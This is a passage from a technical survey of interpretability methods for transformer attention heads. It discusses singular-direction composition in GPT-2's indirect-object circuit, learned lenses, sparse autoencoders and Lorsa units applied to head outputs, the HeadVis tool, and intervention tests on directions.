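|---|---|---|---|
| L7H9 (S-inhibition) | L9H9 (name mover) | query | SV6 |
| L8H6 (S-inhibition) | L9H9 | query | SV2 |
| L8H10 (S-inhibition) | L9H9 | query | SV1 |
| L3H0 (duplicate-token) | L7H9 | value | SV1 and SV2 |
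| L4H11 (previous-token) | L5H5 (induction) | key | none |

SV2 of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's directions. None of the directions in the table is SV0, so an analyst who examined only the direction with the largest gain would have missed them all. The score failed for key composition even though L4H11 and L5H5 do communicate, so either their signal takes up many directions or the score cannot detect it.

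To check that the model uses these directions, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured what they call the inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Removing the highest-scoring direction from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in L7H3, where the effect was small. They also tested keeping only one direction in each S-inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring directions, and to 0.04 when they kept SV0 instead. A handful of directions out of 256 therefore accounted for nearly half of the effect, but the others clearly contributed too.

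### What the inhibition signal contains

Merullo and colleagues then replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one write direction. They used 200 prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. When they set L8H10's output to a multiple of SV1's write direction, L9H9 avoided the first name in the prompt if the multiple had one sign and the second name if it had the other.

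The direction therefore encodes a position in the prompt, and the same vector works whichever names appear there. The token lists are unreadable because a signal to ignore the first name doesn't favour "John" or any other word. L9H9 can use the signal because the vectors it reads at the two names also contain information about which name came first.

This intervention bypasses the S-inhibition head's attention, so it shows how L9H9 responds to such a vector, but not that the S-inhibition head usually supplies one. In a second experiment, Merullo and colleagues swapped the contents of these directions between pairs of real prompts with minimal differences. This reduced the average logit difference between the two names by 97.5%, but switched the model's answer in only 35% of cases. In earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, the best single vector found by direct optimisation achieved 111.5%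 and 45.1%. The inhibition directions thus do nearly as well as a vector optimised for the purpose.

The same directions also affect a task with longer lists. Each prompt names N objects to buy, then repeats N − 1 of them in a new order, and the model has to supply the missing one. A single direction could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues could steer the attention to each object in a short list by using the three directions from L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 together. Each position in the list had its own region of the three-dimensional space, but the regions became small and fragmented when the list had more than nine or ten objects.

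Moving the three heads' outputs into the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Choosing the region requires knowing the position of the right answer, so this is evidence about what the directions control and not a practical way to improve the model. It also suggests that GPT-2 fails on longer lists partly because these heads don't write the right value.

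The composition score can also point to heads that nobody has studied. SV0 of L8H3 had the strongest connection to L9H9's queries of any direction Merullo and colleagues examined, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. L8H3 seems to attend to nouns that fit the current verb. After "I am reading the", it put about 35% of its attention on an earlier mention of a suitable noun such as "book", compared with about 5% when the noun did not suit the verb. Adding −1,000 times its write direction to the stream raised L9H9's attention to the token L8H3 had attended to from 9% to only 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent. A strong connection in the weights is a good reason to investigate a head, but it doesn't show what the connection does or whether a given task depends on it.

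The score is harder to use on many newer models. Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so no single W_QK describes the head at every distance.

### Tracing signals back from the attention score

We can also work backwards from a later head's attention on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the score between two positions into its 64 singular terms and found that a few large positive terms usually accounted for the score. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. If a score of 12 consists of the terms 8, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1 and count as noise, leaving 8 and 5 as the signal.

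The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, often two or three. L8H6 used mostly the same set of about six directions across 256 indirect-object prompts, while the previous-token head L4H11 mostly used one. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used a broad set, presumably because it has to compare whole tokens to tell whether they are identical.

A small number of terms is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 64 terms were random numbers centred on zero and had a positive sum, the largest three or so would typically be enough to reach that sum, because most of the others cancel. A head's use of the same directions on different prompts is more convincing evidence. The rule also discards large negative terms, which Franco and Crovella acknowledge are important for keeping a head from attending to the wrong position.

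They then projected earlier heads' writes onto the signal directions to see which heads had supplied the signal. Their measure multiplies each projection by √τ_k, which splits the gain equally between the two positions, so it only estimates the effect on the score. When they used all 64 directions, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to the name movers' queries. When they used only the signal directions, L8H6 stood out for both L9H9 and L10H0, and L7H3 and L7H9 also became visible for L9H9. All three are S-inhibition heads.

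To trace a whole circuit, Franco and Crovella started at the three name movers and kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70% of the total contribution. They then did the same for each of those heads that put more than half of its attention on one position. This took one run of the model per prompt and no comparison prompts. After they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the remaining heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads.

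The extra heads may be errors or real parts of the computation that the earlier study missed. One of them, L2H8, attends to the verb ("gave" in our example) and feeds both L4H11 and L8H6. Franco and Crovella tested individual connections by subtracting the signal from the stream or adding a second copy of it. For almost every connection they tested, removing the signal made the model worse at the task, and doubling it generally made the model better. Some of these edits changed only the input of one later head, which most closely matches the test described above. The edits typically changed the length of the vector by less than 1%.

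### When do singular directions match features?

These studies treat singular directions as the features that heads look for. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when this is justified for the singular vectors of W_QK.

A result from the 2024 paper explains why they might match. Among rank-1 matrices of a fixed size, the one that gives the highest score to a pair of vectors x and y is proportional to xᵀy, and its singular directions are x and y. If a head has to attend whenever feature x is paired with feature y, training may therefore make x and y a singular pair.

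To test this, Franco and colleagues built a toy model in which they could see the features. Each token is a sum of a few features of varying strengths. One part of the model must recover those strengths from the sum, and an attention head must give high scores to tokens that contain particular pairs of features. The model learns the feature directions and the head's weights together.

In the simplest case, 20 features shared 10 dimensions and the head had to detect one pair of features. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, whose two directions matched the two features. A larger case had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to detect 20 pairs with steadily decreasing scores. All 20 pairs matched singular directions, and the singular values followed the target scores. When a head had to detect more pairs than it had dimensions, the less important features shared directions.

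Overlapping features cannot all match singular directions, because singular directions are perpendicular to each other. In the toy model, the features that the head had to detect became perpendicular to all the others, which allowed them to match singular directions and also made them easier to recover.

The theorems cover parts of this process:

- If the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and only one pair matters to the head, the leading singular directions match that pair exactly after training.
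- If the features are not spread evenly but their inner products are small enough, the match is approximate.
- If the head's weights are fixed and the features can move, a penalty on overlap between features makes them perpendicular.

Each theorem holds either the features or the weights fixed, so none proves that alignment occurs when both change at once, as they do in a real model. The evidence for alignment when several pairs are trained together comes from the toy experiments.

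Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If only a few features cause a head to attend to a token, only a few singular terms should account for the attention. They take the score for that token, subtract the average score of the other tokens, and split the result into singular terms t_k. Their measure of sparsity is the square of the mean of |t_k|, divided by the mean of t_k². It equals 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one of 64 is nonzero. For independent random coefficients and equal gains, it would be around 0.4.

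Franco and colleagues ran an indirect-object prompt through checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The terms became much sparser during training, until one to four of them were typically enough to reconstruct the attention. In a control that rotated the singular directions at random but kept the singular values, the sparsity did not develop. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values cannot explain the sparsity.

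This control shows that training fits the weights to the inputs. Alignment requires this fit, but the fit could also arise in other ways. For example, the paper notes that some singular directions in real models may match a direction shared by many features instead of any single feature. Some heads also showed much less sparsity than others.

The argument about rank-1 matrices also applies to W_OV. If a head has to turn an input feature f into an output g, the most efficient matrix of rank 1 is proportional to fᵀg, so f would be a read direction and g a write direction. The problem with overlapping features applies too. The theorems do not, because they assume that training rewards the right attention scores, whereas the unembedding, several MLPs and many later heads may all use the same write. The sparsity test doesn't apply directly either, since W_OV plays no part in the head's own attention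 score. One could split each write into its 64 terms σ_k (ν · u_k) v_k and compare their sparsity with that of randomly rotated directions, but the paper does not do this. The experiments in *Talking Heads* are better evidence for the write side, although they cover only a few heads.

### A write that an MLP completes

An MLP can also read what a head writes. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2-7B assembles a word from pieces. They took single-token words and split them in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They measured success by the cosine similarity, at layer 30 of 32, between the residual stream at the second piece and the stream for the intact word. The split "poor" scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored only 0.48.

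Both words end in the same piece, "or", so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "err" and "or", replaced layer 1's attention output at "or" with the output from a run on "po" and "or", and measured how far the final representation moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between an unmodified failed run and a successful one. Three heads, L1H24, L1H27 and L1H28, together closed 39%. L1H27 alone closed 17% and the other two as a pair closed 7%, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

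Yet these heads write very little in the direction of the word's own embedding. The mean cosine similarity between their writes and the embedding of the intact word was 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. That is more than chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but it corresponds to about 0.3% of a write's squared length. Projecting the writes onto the vocabulary would be unlikely to show that these heads matter for recognising "poor".

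Attention brings in information about the first piece of the word, and the MLP in the same layer combines it with the second. Busigin and Pinter also tested pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the MLP's output closed 53%. Because an MLP is not linear, we have to run it with and without a write to find its response, whereas we can compute the write's effect on a later head's query from a product of two matrices.

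### Learned lenses

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as at the end of the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens until the very end of the network.

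The tuned lens, which Gema and colleagues used to check their scores, puts a learned translator before the logit lens at each layer ℓ:

TL_ℓ(x) = LL(x A_ℓ + b_ℓ),

where LL is the logit lens. The matrix A_ℓ allows for changes in how layers represent information, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. The resulting predictions were considerably more accurate than those of the logit lens and much less biased. The directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to have a large influence on the model.

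These results concern the whole residual stream, and applying the translator to a single head's write causes new problems. The simplest is that b_ℓ produces a list of tokens even when the head writes zero. We can leave out b_ℓ, but A_ℓ may also add information that the head did not write.

Suppose a head writes only that a text is in French. Later layers use this to favour French words, so the translator may learn to map the "French" direction to a list of French words. That list reflects how later layers usually use the write. If most of the French texts in the training data are about football, the translator may also link the direction to football, even if the model gets the topic from other heads. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens to match the model's own final prediction does not push it to learn more than the model has learned. But the model as a whole has learned much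 more than any one head writes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that when prompts required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show Claude models' final output instead of that step. For S-inhibition heads, a lens with this tendency might show the name that the name movers will later write instead of the signal that the S-inhibition heads write.

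In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate lens for each attention head to map its output to the vocabulary, and concluded that heads are highly specialised. They trained lenses only for GPT-2 Small, and *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the best design and training objective remain open questions. A lens trained separately for each head can learn to use whatever in that head's output happens to predict the answer.

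*Counting Circuits* (2026) restricts this freedom with HeadLens, a method for models that process images and text. HeadLens trains one translator on a layer's combined attention output, then applies it to each head's output after W_O. Because the heads share this translator, it cannot adapt to any single head. According to the paper, this lets HeadLens measure causal contribution, while an unconstrained probe measures only whether information is present.

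That claim goes too far. The shared translator can still learn correlations between the layer's combined output and the answer, then apply them to a head that doesn't help produce the answer. The paper also predicts that heads that contribute little will give weak signals but, as with the logit lens, a write with a very small norm can still yield a confident token list. Random vectors from the head's own write space would be a useful control here too. If their token lists look just as meaningful, much of the meaning probably comes from the translator.

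## Splitting a head's output into features

Singular directions can blend overlapping properties, as in the earlier example with two features. With a third property, no perpendicular pair of directions can match all three.

Suppose a head's writes lie in a plane and express three properties: f_1 = (1, 0) for cities, f_2 = (0.5, 0.87) for rivers and f_3 = (−0.5, 0.87) for mountains. These directions point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. No two are perpendicular, so a perpendicular pair can match at most one of them. Even if two were perpendicular, a perpendicular pair that matched both could not match the third.

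If the head reads three perpendicular inputs and writes cities with a gain of 2 and the others with a gain of 1, its singular values are 2.12 and 1.22 and its write directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). SV0 matches the city feature, while SV1 lies halfway between rivers and mountains. But the head also writes 0.5 along SV0 whenever it writes f_2, even if the text mentions no city. If the gains were equal, the two singular values would be equal and the choice of write directions would be arbitrary.

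A dictionary with all three vectors can describe each of these writes with one entry. However, f_1 + f_3 = f_2, so the write for a river could also be described as the city and mountain features together. We need an extra assumption to choose between the two descriptions. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at once.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the usual design. For a recorded vector a, the autoencoder computes

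f = ReLU((a − b) W_enc + c) and â = Σ_i f_i d_i + b.

The first formula is the encoder. It gives each feature i an activity f_i, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The second formula, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the decoder vectors d_i. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over many examples. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Each d_i has length 1. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the decoder vectors long.

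In the plane, an encoder that uses 2f_1, 2f_2 and 2f_3 with a bias of −1 for each feature correctly identifies any feature written alone. The river write has inner products of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 with the three features, so the encoder returns activities of 0, 1 and 0, because the bias removes the overlap with cities and mountains. Describing the write as a river has a penalty of λ, compared with 2λ for a city plus a mountain. If the head wrote about a city and a mountain together, the autoencoder would wrongly return a river.

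Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. This "TopK" rule sets the number of active features directly, but it still assumes sparsity.

### Assigning features to heads

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) argued for using this method on attention layers. For every layer of GPT-2 Small, they joined the averaged values of all twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an autoencoder to rebuild it. Most of their dictionaries have 24,576 features, and those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. Training on all the heads in a layer together lets a feature span several heads.

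Each decoder vector d_i then consists of twelve slices of 64 numbers, one per head. If d_i,h is the slice for head h, that head's share of feature i is

share = ‖d_i,h‖ / Σ_m ‖d_i,m‖.

This share depends only on the autoencoder's weights. To see which heads activate a feature on a particular prompt, Kissane and colleagues also split the encoder's input to that feature by head. Head h contributes z_h · w_i,h to feature i, where z_h is the head's averaged value vector and w_i,h is the slice of the feature's encoder weights for that head. One can split this contribution further by source position, as with direct logit attribution.

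They recorded the vectors before W_O because the heads' contributions are still separate there. They expected to find the same features as after W_O, since the map between the two is linear. But the training loss can differ a lot, because before W_O it penalizes an error in a direction that W_O nearly removes as much as an error that reaches the residual stream at full strength. The shares also depend on the arbitrary division between W_V and W_O, so it is safer to multiply each slice by its head's W_O before measuring its length.

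### Comparing a singular direction with the dictionary

The same multiplication lets us compare features with singular directions. The vector g_i = d_i,h W_O is the part of feature i that head h writes into the residual stream, so we can calculate its cosine similarity with v_k.

A moderately high cosine is weak evidence of a match, because all the g_i for one head lie in its 64-dimensional write space. Among 24,576 random directions in that space, the closest to any given v_k would typically have a cosine of nearly 0.5 with it, compared with about 0.14 in the full 768-dimensional stream. The comparison should therefore use random vectors from the head's write space as a baseline and leave out features that never activate.

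If v_k matches a feature well, the feature should be active when the coefficient of direction k is large. We can record the coefficient and the feature activities on ordinary text, then list the features whose activity rises most where the coefficient is highest and, separately, where it is most negative. A feature that matches v_k in angle but is inactive when the head writes strongly along v_k is probably a chance match.

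Finally, we need to check whether the direction and its matching features separate the cases that the task requires. In the plane, suppose the model has to distinguish rivers from mountains:

| Write | Amount along SV0 | Amount along SV1 |
|---|---|---|
| River | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| Mountain | −0.5 | 0.87 |

SV1 has a cosine of 0.87 with both relevant features, but the head writes the same amount along it in both cases. SV0 separates the two cases, although its closest match in the dictionary is the city feature, so an analyst who relied on cosines would choose the wrong direction.

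### Features of the heads in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues tested how well their autoencoders preserve the model's predictions by replacing a layer's attention output with its reconstruction. For example, if removing the output raises the model's loss by 0.10 and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.02, the reconstruction recovers 80% of the loss.

| Layer | Average number of active features | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
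|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that removing the whole output is a harsh baseline, so these percentages may overstate how well the autoencoders perform. They recommend reporting the raw losses too. For the interpretability figures, two of them inspected 30 random features per layer and looked for a clear pattern in the text that activated each one. With so few features, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%.

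A feature label is a hypothesis that needs testing. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues examined a feature that seemed to predict "board" when the text repeated a word that had earlier come right before "board". It fired on this pattern, but not in other sentences where the model gave "board" a high probability. One induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in its activity. The feature also fired weakly on other text, so the label fits its strong activity best.

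Another feature in the same model activates inside questions that begin with "Which". Three heads contributed to it, each accounting for more than 10% of the variance, so decomposing any one head's OV matrix would show only part of what activates the feature.

Kissane and colleagues then listed the ten features with the highest share for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. They checked one head, L10H2, without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing its output increased loss on both tasks more than removing the output of any other head in layer 10.

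The 90% estimate depends on how broadly one defines a task. All ten of L5H10's features track the subject of the text, but Kissane and colleagues counted the head as performing several tasks because some of the subjects were unrelated. A larger dictionary might also split one feature into narrower ones, making a head appear to perform more tasks.

Features can also distinguish two heads that seem redundant. L5H1 and L5H5 both perform induction, but L5H1's features mostly required at least two matching tokens before the one to be copied. Kissane and colleagues took real examples with such a match and changed one token so that only one still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43.

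### What counts as position in the indirect-object task

The S-inhibition heads pass on a signal that depends on the position of the repeated name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had left open whether "position" meant the name's absolute position, its distance from the second mention, or something else.

Kissane and colleagues studied layer 5, which contains induction heads. They wrote its attention output as a sum of features plus an error term, the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and then set one feature at a time to zero. Removing any one of three features clearly lowered the logit difference between the two names. All three fired on repeated names that had previously appeared next to the word "and", which suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

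They tested this without the autoencoder, using the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject. They replaced these outputs with ones from prompts that had different names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against removing the outputs. When the replacements came from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained. The word "and" therefore matters a great deal in these prompts, though the remaining 43% may depend on other information.

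This result depends on layers where the reconstructions work well. In layers 1 to 6, replacing a layer's attention output with its reconstruction left the average logit difference roughly unchanged. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the difference fell noticeably. In layers 9 to 11, it rose, but the model's other predictions also changed a lot. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries for these late layers lack features for the negative name movers. They could not trace the whole circuit through features because the reconstruction error was too large in the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

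The loss averages over many kinds of prediction, and the indirect-object task is a tiny part of ordinary text, so an autoencoder can recover over 75% of the loss on general text while missing much of the signal for this task. When a singular direction v_k has no match in the dictionary, we should also project the error term onto v_k. If the error along v_k differs between the two answers, the dictionary has missed part of the task signal.

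*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also keeps the error term when it uses features as the units of a circuit in Gemma-2-2B. Its autoencoders rebuild the residual stream after each of 26 layers and have 425,984 features in total. From 10,700 to 31,100 of these features differ in activity between an original prompt and its altered version, so comparing two prompts can leave thousands of candidates to test even if few features are active at each position.

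### Low-dimensional outputs and dead features

Many features in a dictionary may never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link these dead features to the small number of directions that attention outputs occupy. They recorded 10 million outputs per location in Llama 3.1-8B, subtracted the mean and calculated the effective rank.

The effective rank uses the same formula as Xu's participation ratio, but it computes the shares from the singular values instead of their squares, so weak directions count for more. For singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 and Xu's ratio is 1.38, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

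The effective rank of the attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several model families, including GPT-2. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

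Part of the collapse comes from W_O, which shrinks some of the directions in which the heads' averaged values vary, so the final output varies in fewer directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that the heads' write spaces overlap. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads of dimension 128 in each layer, just enough to fill the stream's 4,096 dimensions if no two heads share a direction, so any overlap leaves some directions unused.

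They then examined published autoencoders for the same model and found many more dead features at locations with low effective rank. A plausible reason is that training starts with decoder vectors in random directions. If the data hardly vary in many of those directions, some features never activate and so never receive a training signal.

Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore initialize the features in the subspace that the outputs occupy. They compute the singular value decomposition of the recorded outputs and project every initial decoder vector onto the span of the leading right singular vectors. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. Training can still move the features outside this subspace.

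With the usual initialisation, 87% of the features in a dictionary of 1 million were dead. The new initialisation, combined with an optimiser called SparseAdam, brought this below 1%. At this size, the new initialisation alone still left many dead features, more than an earlier remedy did, although the abstract attributes the gain to the initialisation. It gave a better reconstruction than that remedy at every dictionary size tested. SparseAdam helps by updating only the parameters with a nonzero gradient, so momentum from earlier steps does not keep moving inactive features.

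The paper calls low rank a key cause of dead features in its conclusion, but says in its discussion that the causal mechanism is unresolved. The evidence fits the second statement better. Changing the initial directions clearly reduces dead features, but SparseAdam's effect shows that the optimiser matters too.

Because of dead features, a dictionary's nominal size is a poor guide to its coverage. If 87% of 1 million features are dead, about 130,000 are left for the whole layer. If none of them matches a head's singular direction, the cause may be how the autoencoder was trained rather than anything about the head.

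The learned features can also change between training runs. *Position* (2025), which calls on interpretability researchers to prioritise feature consistency, cites a paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. A simple safeguard is to repeat the comparison with a second dictionary. If v_k matches a feature in only one dictionary, the match is not good evidence about the model.

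### Replacing heads with many small units

An autoencoder takes the attention output as given, so its features don't explain why the model attended where it did. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns new attention heads as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained these heads to predict an attention layer's output from its input.

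Each Lorsa unit has a rank-1 OV matrix, so it reads along one direction r and writes along one direction w. If ν′ is the average of the input over earlier positions, weighted by the unit's attention, the unit writes (ν′ · r) w. This has the same form as one singular term, σ_k (ν · u_k) v_k. However, the write directions of different units need not be perpendicular, and units can attend to different positions, whereas all 64 singular terms of an ordinary head share one attention pattern.

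In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 units. Only the 64 units with the largest outputs contribute at each position. In Llama 3.1-8B they used about 32,000 units per layer, with 128 active at each position. Giving every unit its own query and key weights would have taken too much compute, so units share these weights in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. A group is therefore much like an ordinary head whose output dimensions switch on and off separately.

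The method recovered units that behave like known types of head, including induction heads, name movers, copy-suppression heads and successor heads (which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday"). One induction unit in Pythia-160M responded only to "you" and corresponded about equally to two of the model's original heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, some units attend to words on one theme, such as the presidency, from every later position in the sentence.

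He and colleagues also found a group of units for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other units do the same for 62.

To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each unit from the text that activates it most, then tested how well the description predicted the unit's activity. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3. The other 15 showed no significant difference, so the two methods are roughly equal on this measure. With 24 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

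A high score means someone can describe when a unit is active, but the original model may compute the same output differently. This risk is greater for Lorsa than for an autoencoder because Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. Its errors were also correlated with those of autoencoders trained on the same layer, so the two methods may agree and still both miss the same signal. Most Lorsa units were inactive, and early attempts to find units that communicate through queries or keys failed.

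### Heads with several roles in HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 for studying whole heads on a wide range of text. The tool plots all the heads in a model by measures such as layer or induction score, so an analyst can pick out unusual ones. For a chosen head, it shows attention patterns on example texts and the tokens involved most strongly. It also splits the attention score into pairs of features, and the head's output into what the head reads and what it writes.

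Another view plots the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main axes of variation, using the token pairs that produce its largest outputs. The output plot resembles the centred decomposition of writes described earlier, but each point is the part of a write that comes from one source position. Separate clusters suggest that the head has more than one role.

One early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 showed three clusters. Earlier work had found that this head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". But the clusters and feature analysis did not fully describe even how the head handles years. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from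 1000 to 1986.

A head in the middle layers gave the opposite result. Researchers knew it for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the text that activated it most strongly contained one. Its outputs formed one continuous cloud. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, whether that was an answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Different features were active in each case, but the head's key weights mapped them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role that needs many dimensions, though they checked only a handful of examples.

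They also found a head that attends to the place that does not belong. They tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was hard to see in ordinary text. In one passage, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written features about Zambia at that position, which a list of attended tokens would not show. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

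These cases make it harder to treat a feature as a single direction. Copying is one operation, but its output depends on the token copied, so a method that gives each feature one write direction has to split copying into many features. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 candidate features for induction, each apparently tied to particular tokens, and 450 of them passed a test of induction behaviour. Luger and colleagues argue that it may be better to treat such a family of features as one operation of high rank. Singular directions also split the operation, into at most 64 perpendicular parts.

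The two groups also seem to disagree about whether features are spread over several heads. He et al. report that about 25% of Lorsa units are, while Luger et al. know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Much of the disagreement arises because they count different things. He et al. count learned units, and one unit can correspond to two heads that each perform induction, as the "you" unit does. Luger et al. look for a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and appears only when several are taken together.

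### Testing dictionaries on a known circuit

Researchers can use the indirect-object task to check a dictionary against information that the circuit is known to use. Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the subject, and which of the two names comes first. For each value of an attribute, such as "the indirect object is Mary", they built a supervised feature by averaging a head's activations over the prompts with that value and subtracting the average over all prompts.

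They could approximate an activation as the overall average plus three of these features, one for each attribute. To change Mary to another name, they subtracted the feature for Mary and added the one for the other name. The resulting prediction matched the one they got by inserting activations from a prompt that contained the other name more than 80% of the time. These features are also a useful benchmark for singular directions, because the difference between two of them is the average difference in activation that we want a task-relevant direction to capture.

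Makelov and colleagues then compared them with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, one trained on indirect-object prompts and the other on general web text. Both found many features with sensible labels for the task, but they were much less useful for changing the model's answer:

- Autoencoders trained on the task could change the order of the names by editing up to six features. They had limited success with the indirect object's identity.
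- Autoencoders trained on web text often needed edits to 32 or more features before the effect was clear, and sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction.
- As a control, they trained autoencoders on the task with decoder vectors fixed at random. These controlled the model about as well as the autoencoders trained on web text.

The last result is a reason not to judge a dictionary by its labels, because a feature may fire reliably when Mary is the indirect object and still account for only a small part of the signal that later components use.

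Autoencoders may learn no feature for some signals. The queries of the name mover L10H0 contain both the subject and the indirect object, and removing the information about either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Autoencoders trained on the task consistently learned features for individual indirect objects, but for few subjects. The supervised features for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, so Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect-object part of the activations and trained again. The more they shrank it, the more subject features the autoencoders learned. A slightly stronger signal can therefore keep an autoencoder from learning features for another signal that matters just as much to the answer.

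The autoencoders had the opposite problem with the order of the names. Order has only two values, but they split it into ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning in common. These features were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so they were not just noise. In a toy model with two clusters of data, an autoencoder with many suitable random features can achieve a lower loss than one with a single ideal feature for each cluster, so the training objective can favour splitting even with unlimited data. If a singular direction separates the two orders but doesn't closely match any of these features, it may describe the order better than they do.

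Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders extensively, so better training might narrow the gap. They also tested only one task in one small model. Their choice of attributes favours the supervised features, since the model could organise the same information differently. To reduce this bias, in their main editing test they ignored the labels and searched for the features that brought the activation closest to its target.

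## Testing by intervention whether a direction matters

To find out whether the model uses a direction, we change how much the head writes along it, leave the rest of the head's output unchanged, and see what happens to the model's answer.

### Removing, averaging and swapping

Let v be a direction of length 1 and q = y · v the amount the head writes along it. We replace q with another number r:

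y′ = y + (r − q) v.

The later layers then run on the edited stream. There are three common choices of r:

- With r = 0, we remove the component along v. This tests whether the model needs anything the head writes in this direction, including a part that is the same on every prompt.
- With r equal to the average of q over many prompts, we keep the constant part and remove only the variation. This tests whether it matters that the amount differs between prompts.
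- With r taken from a contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence with the two names' roles exchanged, we give the model the value that goes with the other answer. This tests whether that one difference is enough to move the answer.

Millidge and Black deleted a singular direction's term, σ_k u_kᵀ v_k, from W_OV. Setting r = 0 for that direction has the same effect, except that deleting the term changes what the head writes at every position. Ahmad and colleagues use learned masks to scale many such terms at once.

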